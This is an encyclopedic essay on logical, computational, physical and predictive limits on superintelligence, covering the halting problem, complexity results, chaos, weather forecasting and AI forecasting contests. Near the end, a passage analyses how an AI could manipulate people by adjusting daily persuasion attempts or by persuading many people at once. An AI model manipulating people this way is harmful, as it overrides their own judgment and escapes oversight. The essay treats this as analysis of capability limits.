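In an exchange with Grim published in 1993, Alvin Plantinga replied that an omniscient being has to know each truth, but the truths need not form a set. Mathematicians make claims about all sets although there is no set of all sets. Grim answered that similar reasoning threatens any talk of "all truths", even if they don't form a set. Philosophers have not settled this dispute. A machine with finite memory falls short of omniscience in any case, because it can store only finitely many sentences and arithmetic alone has infinitely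 many truths.

Unlimited attributes can also conflict with one another. A being that cannot fail may be unable to know what it is like to fear failure, so its power would limit its knowledge. In a 2008 article and the book *Maximal God* (2017), Yujin Nagasawa responds to such conflicts by dropping the requirement that each attribute be unlimited, and proposes instead that God has the greatest consistent combination of power, knowledge and goodness. An argument that two unlimited attributes are incompatible would then show only that God lacks at least one of them in unlimited form, not that God does not exist.

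Critics reply that this makes the idea of God very hard to test, because it leaves open how much power the greatest combination contains. There may also be no single greatest combination. If one consistent combination has more power and another has more knowledge, ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give each quality.

A machine cannot be unlimited in the strict sense, because that would require abilities that contradict one another. A weaker definition, the greatest combination of abilities that is jointly possible, avoids the contradiction, but someone must decide how much each ability counts before combinations can be ranked. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent, is the best agent on average only after someone has fixed how much each environment counts.

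### The halting problem

Some abilities that sound consistent are impossible. For example, Alan Turing's work of 1936 shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

If such a tool, $H$, existed, a programmer could write a program $D$ that reads the text of another program, uses $H$ to check whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. If $H$ outputs "halts", $D$ loops forever, and if $H$ outputs "runs forever", $D$ stops. When $D$ is given its own text, either output from $H$ is wrong. The sequence that defeats any given predictor works in the same way.

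The theorem rules out a single tool that always answers and is always right. It allows a tool that answers correctly for most programs and replies "don't know" to the rest, and it allows a proof that a particular program halts. It also allows a complete answer for some large and difficult classes of programs. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online group made up largely of amateurs, finished determining which five-state Turing machines (a very simple kind of computer) halt when started on a blank tape. Of those that halt, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps.

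The theorem concerns computers with unlimited memory. A device with $n$ bits of memory and no outside input has only $2^n$ possible states, so if it runs for more than $2^n$ steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. In principle, a larger computer could find out whether the device stops by waiting that long. For a memory of only 300 bits, the wait might be $2 \times 10^{90}$ steps, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

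The theorem also assumes that a computer could simulate everything an AI does. Genewein and colleagues call this assumption widely accepted but not undisputed. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. Today's AI systems are ordinary programs, so the assumption holds for them.

### Gödel's theorems

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. The first theorem, in J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 form, states that for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove. The second theorem states that no such system can prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic to express the claim.

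A version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows from the unsolvability of the halting problem. Suppose that some formal system proved only truths, and that for every program it proved either that the program halts or that it doesn't. A computer could then solve the halting problem by going through all possible proofs in order of length until it found one that settled whether a given program halts. No computer can do this for every program, so there is no such system.

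An AI that reasons from one fixed, consistent list of axioms cannot derive every truth of arithmetic. It can add axioms, as mathematicians do. For example, the usual axioms of arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, a statement about certain sequences of whole numbers, but the stronger axioms of set theory can. Each enlarged system still leaves some truths of arithmetic unprovable, so the process never ends.

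Incompleteness doesn't favour people over machines. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later Penrose, argued that a person can see that a system's Gödel sentence is true even though the system can't prove it. The usual reply is that seeing this requires knowing that the system is consistent, which people often can't know. Incompleteness has also been a poor guide to which famous problems can't be solved. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, had a proof by November 2026.

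The second theorem bears more directly on self-improvement. An AI cannot prove from its own axioms that a successor with the same axioms will never prove a falsehood, because such a proof would also show that the axioms are consistent. Mathematicians face the same limit with their own axioms and still do mathematics.

### Two agents that predict each other

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert proved limits on prediction that do not depend on how fast a computer is. Wolpert defines an inference device as anything with a setup, which fixes the question it is answering, and a conclusion, which is either yes or no. It might be an astronomer with a telescope or a computer forecasting the weather. A device can infer a quantity if, for every question of the form "does the quantity have this value?", some setup guarantees that the device's conclusion is right.

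Two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. The proof takes a few lines. Write the conclusions as $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, each equal to $1$ for yes or $-1$ for no. If the first device can infer the second's conclusion, it has a setup for the question "is the second answering yes?", which guarantees

$$Y_1 = Y_2.$$

If the second device can infer the first's conclusion, it has a setup for "is the first answering no?", which guarantees

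$$Y_2 = -Y_1.$$

Someone could choose both setups at once, and then $Y_1$ would have to equal $-Y_1$, which is impossible. Exactly one of the two devices is right, whatever they answer.

This would be true in a perfectly predictable universe with unlimited computing power. It depends on the devices being part of the universe they predict. Wolpert also defines a "strong" inference device, the counterpart of a universal computer that can imitate other computers, and shows that no universe can contain more than one. This result resembles the argument about the two omnipotent agents and the feather, but it applies to physical machines. He derives limits on devices that control things as well as on those that predict them.

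The theorem allows that one device may be able to infer everything about another, so long as the other can't do the same in return. Two rival AIs could each predict nearly everything the other does and fail only on questions built to cross in this way. The theorem also doesn't conflict with the agents of Meulemans and colleagues that form consistent predictions of one another, because those agents predict with probabilities. Each can assign a chance of one half when the questions cross. In the later paper *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a device may also reach no conclusion for some setups, much as a program may never halt.

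### Problems that take too long

A problem that a computer can solve in principle may still take longer than anyone can wait. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size $n$ of the input. They count a problem as efficiently solvable if this number grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, and call this polynomial time. An algorithm that needs $2^n$ steps takes twice as long each time $n$ increases by one.

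Theorists have proved that some problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. For example, deciding who would win from a given position in chess, played on boards of any size and with no limit on the length of the game, takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported a milder limit that OpenAI established in November 2026. It concerns multiplying two square tables of numbers with $n$ rows, which takes about $n^3$ steps by the schoolbook method. Researchers had been lowering that exponent since the late 1960s. An AI-generated algorithm lowered it to 9/4 in October, and an AI-generated proof established in November that it can go no lower. With the best possible method, doubling the number of rows therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 8. A superintelligence could find a more convenient algorithm, but it could not beat that growth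 rate.

The most famous open question in complexity theory is whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on a blog by two complexity theorists, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 friendships, which a computer can do quickly. But three billion users can form more than $10^{2200}$ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this kind of search, so a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

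Nearly all experts believe that P and NP are different, in which case no such algorithm exists. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported raising his probability from 95% to 96% in November 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. The counterpart concerns two formulas for tables of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, which differ only in that the determinant subtracts some of the products that the permanent adds. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but the new proofs show that no circuit of additions and multiplications can calculate permanents in a polynomial number of steps. Aaronson thinks a proof that P ≠ NP could come within a week or not for a year or more, while according to the Computational Complexity post, readers should not expect one soon.

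### A conjectured limit that became a theorem

When an exact solution takes too long to compute, an approximate one may be good enough. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns how good an approximation can be. OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of the conjecture in October 2026.

A simplified unique game gives each person in a network an unknown number from 0 to 9. Each rule links two people, for instance "Ben's number is Ana's plus 3", with counting starting again at 0 after 9. If all the rules can hold together, a solver can easily find the numbers by trying each of the ten values for Ana and working outwards, since each rule leaves only one possibility for the next person. If a few of the rules are faulty, this method fails, because the error from one faulty rule carries into every number worked out from it.

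The theorem uses strings of bits instead of the digits 0 to 9. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's release, gives the exact statement. For any two numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2, there is a fixed string length for which it is NP-hard to tell games where at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the rules can hold from games where at most $\delta$ can. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. For example, if both numbers are 0.01, it is NP-hard to tell games that are at least 99% solvable from games that are at most 1% solvable.

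This difficulty carries over to many practical problems. For example, an organiser might want to split a crowd into two groups so that as many friendships as possible cross between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The theorem implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who noticed that OpenAI's release also contains direct proofs for this problem and others like it.

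A logical formula may consist of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and MAX SAT is the problem of making each variable true or false so that as many clauses as possible are satisfied. If every clause has three different variables, tossing a coin for each variable satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only when all three of its parts are false. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP*, showed that when clauses of different lengths are mixed, no fast algorithm can guarantee 7/8 of the best possible result, or even 0.8734 of it when clauses have up to nine variables.

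All these results depend on P and NP being different. The Unique Games theorem proves that finding a good approximate solution is, in many cases, as hard as finding an exact one, but nobody has yet proved that finding an exact one is hard.

### A conjectured limit that turned out to be false

The opposite happened to the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied, where each clause has at most three variables. The hypothesis is that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of variables. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and researchers used it to derive hundreds of other limits.

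It is false. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI published an algorithm with a running time of roughly

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

and Anthropic followed with its own. The exponent grows a little more slowly than $n$, so for large enough formulas it falls below $cn$ for every positive $c$. A still stronger version of the hypothesis fell with it.

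A formula "large enough" for Anthropic's algorithm to beat the best older ones is too large for anyone to write down. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated that, even after improvements, a formula with as many clauses as variables would need about $2^{420}$ clauses, or $10^{126}$. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is $2^{8{,}600{,}000{,}000}$ variables. Majdoddin also proved that better constants would not help much, since no algorithm built on the same plan gains anything for general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

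Most of the derived limits survive with small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. This hypothesis rules out running times of $2^{n^c}$ for any fixed $c$ below 1, such as $2^{n^{0.99}}$.

Someone listing the limits on superintelligence in September 2026 might well have included the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted weeks later. The evidence for a conjectured limit is largely that clever people have failed to find a way around it, and their failure is weaker evidence that a much better searcher would also fail. Proved limits, such as the undecidability of the halting problem, do not have this weakness. P ≠ NP has far more support than the Exponential Time Hypothesis had, but it remains unproved.

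### Worst cases and typical cases

Complexity results mostly concern the worst case. If P and NP are different, then every fast algorithm for 3-SAT fails on some formulas, but it may succeed on all the formulas that anyone cares about. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve formulas with millions of variables, because those formulas have structure that a program can exploit. If A is true and one clause is "not A or B", then B must be true, which may force C, and so on, so a single guess can settle thousands of variables. Random formulas are hardest for such programs near 4.3 clauses per variable. With far fewer clauses, a solution is usually easy to find.

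The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found a tour of 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest possible. The exponential-time result for chess is about the game generalised to boards of any size, so it does not limit how well a program can play on the usual 64 squares.

Even so, some problems do seem hard in typical cases. Cryptography depends on them, since a code hard to break only in rare cases would be useless. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) gives the name "Optiland" to a world that gets most of the practical benefits of P = NP while its codes stay unbroken, and suggests that AI is bringing us there. If that is right, P ≠ NP would be a real limit that a superintelligence might rarely run into.

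Quantum computers would not remove these limits. They do not simply try every answer at once. For a search with no structure to exploit, the best possible quantum method reduces $N$ steps to about $\sqrt{N}$, which turns $2^{200}$ into $2^{100}$. A theorem in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no questions about huge collections of random bits, quantum computers can have no more than a polynomial advantage on most inputs.

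### The physical bounds

Physics limits how little energy computing can use, how fast a piece of matter can compute, how much it can store, and how quickly its parts can communicate. The table gives values for one kilogram of matter, or at room temperature where temperature matters.

| Limit | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to erase one bit (Landauer) | $kT \ln 2$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules |
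| Processing rate (Bremermann) | $mc^2/h$ | $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits per second |
| Information in a ball of radius 10 cm (Bekenstein) | $2\pi R E/(\hbar c \ln 2)$ | $2.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits |
| Distance a signal can travel | $ct$ | 30 cm per nanosecond |
| Operations by Lloyd's computer | $2mc^2/(\pi\hbar)$ | $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ per second |

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the temperature, $m$ the mass, $E = mc^2$ the energy, $R$ the radius, $c$ the speed of light, $t$ the time, $h$ Planck's constant and $\hbar = h/2\pi$.

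In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd described the computer in the last row, which has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre and devotes all the energy in its mass to computing. It would run at hundreds of millions of degrees, much like a contained nuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to build anything like it. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it.

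Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain vary widely. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found $10^{15}$ operations per second more likely than not to be enough. Lloyd's computer is about $5 \times 10^{35}$ times as fast as that. A machine that achieved only one part in $10^{20}$ of Lloyd's limit would still be thousands of trillions of times as fast as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. These comparisons cover only raw speed, which is not the same as intelligence. A single high-end AI chip already performs about $10^{15}$ simple operations per second, but without the right program and training it is no match for a person.

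The energy limit is much closer to the brain's estimated performance. A brain uses about 20 watts, which at room temperature is enough to erase at most $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. That is seven million times the brain's estimated $10^{15}$ operations per second, though the real gap is smaller because one arithmetic operation may erase many bits. But machines can use far more power than a brain, and a gigawatt data centre uses as much as 50 million brains.

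The speed of light seriously constrains very large minds. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. But a mind far larger than a brain could still send signals across itself as quickly as a brain does. Fast nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide, and light travels 450 kilometres in that time.

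These bounds mean that computing power cannot grow forever in a fixed amount of matter. A machine that started at the brain's speed and became ten times as fast every year would reach Lloyd's limit in the thirty-sixth year. But the bounds give very little reason to doubt that AI could far exceed people, because people are so far below them.

Hardware at the limit of physics would also not remove the need for good algorithms. If Lloyd's computer tested one combination per operation, it would take about 94 years to try every combination of true and false for 200 variables, and around $10^{32}$ years for 300. For 3-SAT, the best proven algorithms take only about $1.31^n$ steps for $n$ variables, leaving aside smaller factors. For 200 variables, that is roughly $10^{23}$ steps instead of $10^{60}$, which is a larger gain than the speedup from a brain to Lloyd's computer.

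### Feats that the limits leave open

A table by Genewein and colleagues lists six limits on superintelligence, including logic, complexity and fundamental physics. Another is ignorance, which includes the limited precision of measurements and so restricts both prediction and control.

The remaining two limits are more mundane and may matter sooner. The first is that the world runs in real time. If researchers cannot simulate an organism, an economy or the weather precisely enough, they have to run the experiment and wait, and a faster computer does not make a mouse age faster. The second is that physical manipulation is limited. Some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot exist in a finite space or with finite energy, and building the others takes time, energy and materials.

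Besides "curing" ageing, the feats that Genewein and colleagues leave open include simulating a full human brain and restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. The limits apply to bits, steps and joules, so they rarely settle whether feats described in terms of bodies and ecosystems are possible. A feat is easy to judge when it can be stated in the same terms as the limits. For example, a superintelligence could not send a message faster than light or write a program that solves the halting problem.

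Ageing is harder to judge. No known theorem or law of physics prevents a mammal from living much longer than people do, and bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years. But this doesn't show that anyone could make a person who is already 80 live that long. Some lost biodiversity may be impossible to restore, even for a superintelligence. If a species died out and left no DNA and no detailed description, the information needed to recreate it may no longer exist.

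## Limits on predicting the world

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could calculate the whole future with certainty. Wolpert's theorems rule out some predictions by a machine that is part of the world it predicts. A real machine also has to measure things, and every measurement has some error. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this error puts a low limit on how well some things can be predicted, even by a machine with as much computing power as physics allows. People can be close to the best possible performance at a task because the task is easy, like tic-tac-toe, or because no person or machine could do it well.

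### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), published by the research group AI Impacts, uses the example of a simplified pinball table with three round disks. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the disks are separated by gaps $L$ of 5 cm. The ball moves without friction and bounces off the disks like light off a mirror, so school geometry is enough to work out its path.

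Now take two possible paths that run parallel, a tiny distance $d$ apart, and hit the same disk. Because the disk is curved, they meet its surface at angles that differ by at least $d/R$. Reflection doubles the difference. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the two paths are at least

$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d$$

apart. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error of $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it altogether.

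If $D$ is the largest error that a forecaster can tolerate and $d_0$ is the error at the start, the number of bounces the forecaster can predict is about

$$N = \frac{\ln(D/d_0)}{\ln 5}.$$

If the prediction can be off by up to 2 cm, measuring the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre makes about 3.3 bounces predictable. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds only $\ln 1000 / \ln 5 \approx 4.3$ bounces, for a total of 7.6. The same formula holds for other chaotic systems, with the growth rate of the error in place of $\ln 5$. Prediction time grows with the logarithm of precision, so each extra step into the future requires improving precision by the same factor again.

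Heninger argues that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. The principle would allow roughly 22 bounces for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second. The width of an atom is still a reasonable practical limit, because the surfaces of the ball and the disks are made of atoms in constant motion. The correction also makes little difference to the argument, because the ten extra bounces would require nearly ten million times the precision.

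### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is about two weeks. It goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a more severe problem, now often called the real butterfly effect. Errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems, and then spread to the large ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If halving the error added five days, halving it again two and a half, and so on, even perfect measurement would never add more than ten days. In pinball, each thousandfold improvement adds another four bounces, so the equations set no such limit.

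Later estimates are slightly longer. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) cite one study in which a tenfold cut in today's starting errors would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other researchers ran the same model twice from almost identical starting points and found limits of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

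Vonich and Hakim then tested the limit with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. They ran forecasts for 2020 from the recorded starting conditions and compared them with the weather that followed. They worked backwards through the model to find small changes to the starting conditions that would have improved each forecast, repeating this over hundreds of rounds. The changes were about as large as ordinary errors in weather records. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average across 732 forecasts, and by 77% in the worst case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts tuned over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some detectable skill lasted 33.

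Finding those changes required knowing how the weather turned out, and nobody can yet find them in advance. Some of them also made up for mistakes in GraphCast itself. The new starting conditions cut the error in GraphCast's four-day forecasts by 62%, but in those of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. Part of this difference has technical causes, such as Pangu-Weather taking in only one of the two starting moments that GraphCast uses.

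AI weather models may also be unsuitable for finding the limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes their lack of a real butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast events. The team trained 12 AI models on a simulated system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A model trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. A model trained on the full data behaved much more like the real system, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves forward one hour at a time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarser models learn the average influence of small events without the fast-growing errors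 those events cause.

If small events set the limit, researchers cannot find it with a model that ignores them. Vonich and Hakim disagree that small events matter so much. Their tuned forecasts followed the real atmosphere for a month, and they think the easiest explanation is that small errors have only a weak effect on large weather patterns. The question is open, but the dispute is over how many weeks ahead the weather can be forecast. A superintelligence might double or triple the useful range of today's forecasts, but none of this evidence suggests that it could forecast the weather on a particular day next year.

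Past estimates of limits in this field have been wrong, though. One older estimate, mentioned by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, was that learning to forecast from past weather alone would take $10^{30}$ years of records. It assumed that forecasters would look for a past day that closely resembled today. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures.

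### Predicting lives and hits

In a 2020 study, Matthew Salganik and colleagues also measured how predictable people's lives are. They had 160 teams try to predict how 15-year-olds in the United States and their families were doing. The teams had thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 families, collected since the child's birth. The researchers scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for outcomes such as eviction, little better than a simple model with four variables.

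So many methods failed in the same way that the information was probably missing from the data. But 4,000 families is a small sample, and a stronger system with millions of records and more detail on each person might do better. The study put a limit on what the methods of the time could learn from those files, but it may be possible to know much more about a teenager.

An earlier experiment came closer to testing whether an outcome can be predicted at all. Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let about 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They put some of the listeners into eight groups and showed them how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. The groups had the same songs and similar listeners, but different hits. One song of middling quality came first out of 48 in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly,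 so quality had some predictive value. But early downloads attracted more downloads, and even a forecaster who knew everything about the songs and average tastes could not have predicted which group would make that song a hit.

### What the forecasting contests of 2026 measured

In 2026, AI caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about elections, wars and the economy. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, open to people and machines. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in September. No AI had won before. People had taken the top two places in the previous round, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which warns that a contest of about fifty questions involves a lot of luck.

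Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals' lead in points per question was:

| Season | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the last of these statistically insignificant. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July, using a separate benchmark that compares AI with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record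 in earlier contests.

Whether there are limits that neither people nor AI can pass is the key question according to Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian reprint of an article from The Economist. A tie between people and bots does not answer it. Both could be close to the ceiling, or both could be far below it and make similar mistakes. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, shows why contests are bad at telling these cases apart. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If an event has probability $p$ given everything a forecaster could find out, and the forecast is $q$, the expected score is

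$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

No skill can remove the first term. If $p$ is 0.7, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21. Someone who says 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22, which is almost as good, and it would take more than 300 such questions to distinguish the two reliably.

The ceiling also moves when forecasters learn more. Suppose that new information splits those events into two equal groups, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. The best possible score falls from 0.21 to 0.17. A superintelligence could therefore outperform other forecasters by finding better information as well as by reasoning better about the information everyone has. Stronger evidence of a ceiling would be a series of AI models that stopped improving at forecasting even as they kept improving at other work and gained access to more information. Scores relative to people cannot show whether forecasting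 has stopped improving in this way, and the bots have been level with the professionals for only two seasons.

The contests also cover a narrow range of questions. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer, points out in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus questions are all short-term. The point is fair, since a tie over a few months is weak evidence about forecasts for the next decade. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists other gaps. About a year before that piece, AI did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Causal questions are harder still, because history happens only once. To study them, the Forecasting Research Institute uses the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on.

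Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. He says top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, and gives this as one example. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for repeated misses in the same direction than for a single miss.

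### When the data cannot contain the answer

Chaos makes the future hard to predict because it depends on details too small to measure. Sometimes prediction is limited instead by ordinary facts that nobody recorded, and more precise measurement does not help. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski make this argument in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, first released in September 2025. They call this an identification problem, meaning that a larger sample does not reduce the uncertainty.

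One of their examples is an American election poll from May 2024. Of the people who answered, 54.4% supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those the pollsters contacted had answered. If $r$ is the response rate, $a$ the support among people who answered and $u$ the support among people who did not, total support is

$$ra + (1-r)u.$$

The poll contains no information about $u$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The data alone therefore allow any level of support between 0.7% and 99.4%. Contacting a million more people would not narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same.

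Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't answer are like similar people who do. Dominitz and Manski consider this assumption popular but not credible. Weaker assumptions are more credible but give less precise answers. Allowing for even a difference of up to five percentage points in Trump's support between the two groups puts his overall support between about 49.5% and 59.3%, which leaves it unclear whether he had a majority.

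Medicine has the same problem, and no survey can fix it, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. Suppose 60% of patients take drug A and 70% of those who do recover. If every patient had taken it, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 42% to 82%. A trial that assigns drugs at random can determine the rate, provided that patients take the drug they are given and stay in the trial.

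The arithmetic applies to any intelligence. A superintelligence that had only the poll could not narrow the range without making an assumption that the poll could not confirm. Dominitz and Manski also predict that AI on its present path will not be better than people at choosing credible assumptions. This prediction is weaker, because they suggest that pollsters could estimate the gap by following up people who did not answer and comparing polls with election results, and an AI could do that over far more elections than a human team could. They also allow that a different kind of AI might find an approach nobody can now imagine. Their argument is about the limit on what reasoning can get from a fixed set of data. An AI that can collect new data faces that limit only until the new data arrive, though some experiments are slow.

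### Steering instead of predicting

All of these limits apply to an observer who makes a forecast and then waits. An agent that can act can also steer away from what it can't predict. Professional pinball players are no better than beginners at predicting 12 bounces, but they score far more because they keep the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. As Heninger notes, they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers.

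Correcting errors as they arise works even in a chaotic system. Suppose a device could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre before every bounce and nudge the ball back on course. The error would grow to half a millimetre by the next disk, where the device would correct it, so the ball could follow a planned path for as long as the device kept working. Without corrections, the same error would exceed a disk's radius after four bounces.

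Chaos can even make steering take less effort, because small pushes have large effects. To move the ball by a centimetre five bounces later, the device would need to shift it only about three thousandths of a millimetre. In the 1980s NASA used this kind of sensitivity to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet with very little fuel.

An agent can also choose plans that work whatever happens. A farmer with irrigation has less need to know when it will rain. An insurer cannot predict which houses will burn, but if 100,000 houses each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire each year, between 80 and 120 will have one in about 95% of years. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact course is not, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. In some systems, however, the statistics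 also change unpredictably.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that chaos makes intelligence useless, but to steer a chaotic system, an agent has to keep observing it and acting on it faster than errors grow. A single push is not enough, since waving a hand can change next month's weather but nobody can choose what it changes to. If the agent loses contact with the system, the effects of its earlier actions become unpredictable.

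Other people may also be trying to influence the outcome. They can correct for what the agent does, or deliberately make themselves hard to predict. Someone who chooses between rock, paper and scissors by rolling a die will win, lose and draw equally often on average, even against a superintelligence.

### Claims that depend on long-range prediction

Some claims about superintelligence do need prediction far beyond these limits. They include claims that it could foresee the course of history, guarantee that a complicated plan will succeed, or release a single message or invention and have events unfold exactly as intended over many years with no further action. Stories about brilliant machines often contain such plans. The machine would have to know how thousands of people would react to one another and to news that some of them had not yet heard.

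Many other abilities claimed for superintelligence require little or no long-range prediction. A system can prove a theorem, design a chip or find a flaw in a program without predicting the weather or the stock market. It can also outperform people at forecasting without seeing far ahead. A trader who is right slightly more often than everyone else can make a lot of money, and a storm warning that comes two days earlier can save lives.

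Limits on prediction may only partly restrict manipulation. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over the long term. They also say it is unresolved how much chaos affects the brain as a whole. Even if they are right, an AI that talks to someone every day can see how each attempt went and adjust the next one. An AI that wants to persuade a million people only has to predict how many will agree, much as an advertiser does not need to know which customers will buy.

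## How far intelligence turns into power, and what arguments about catastrophe need

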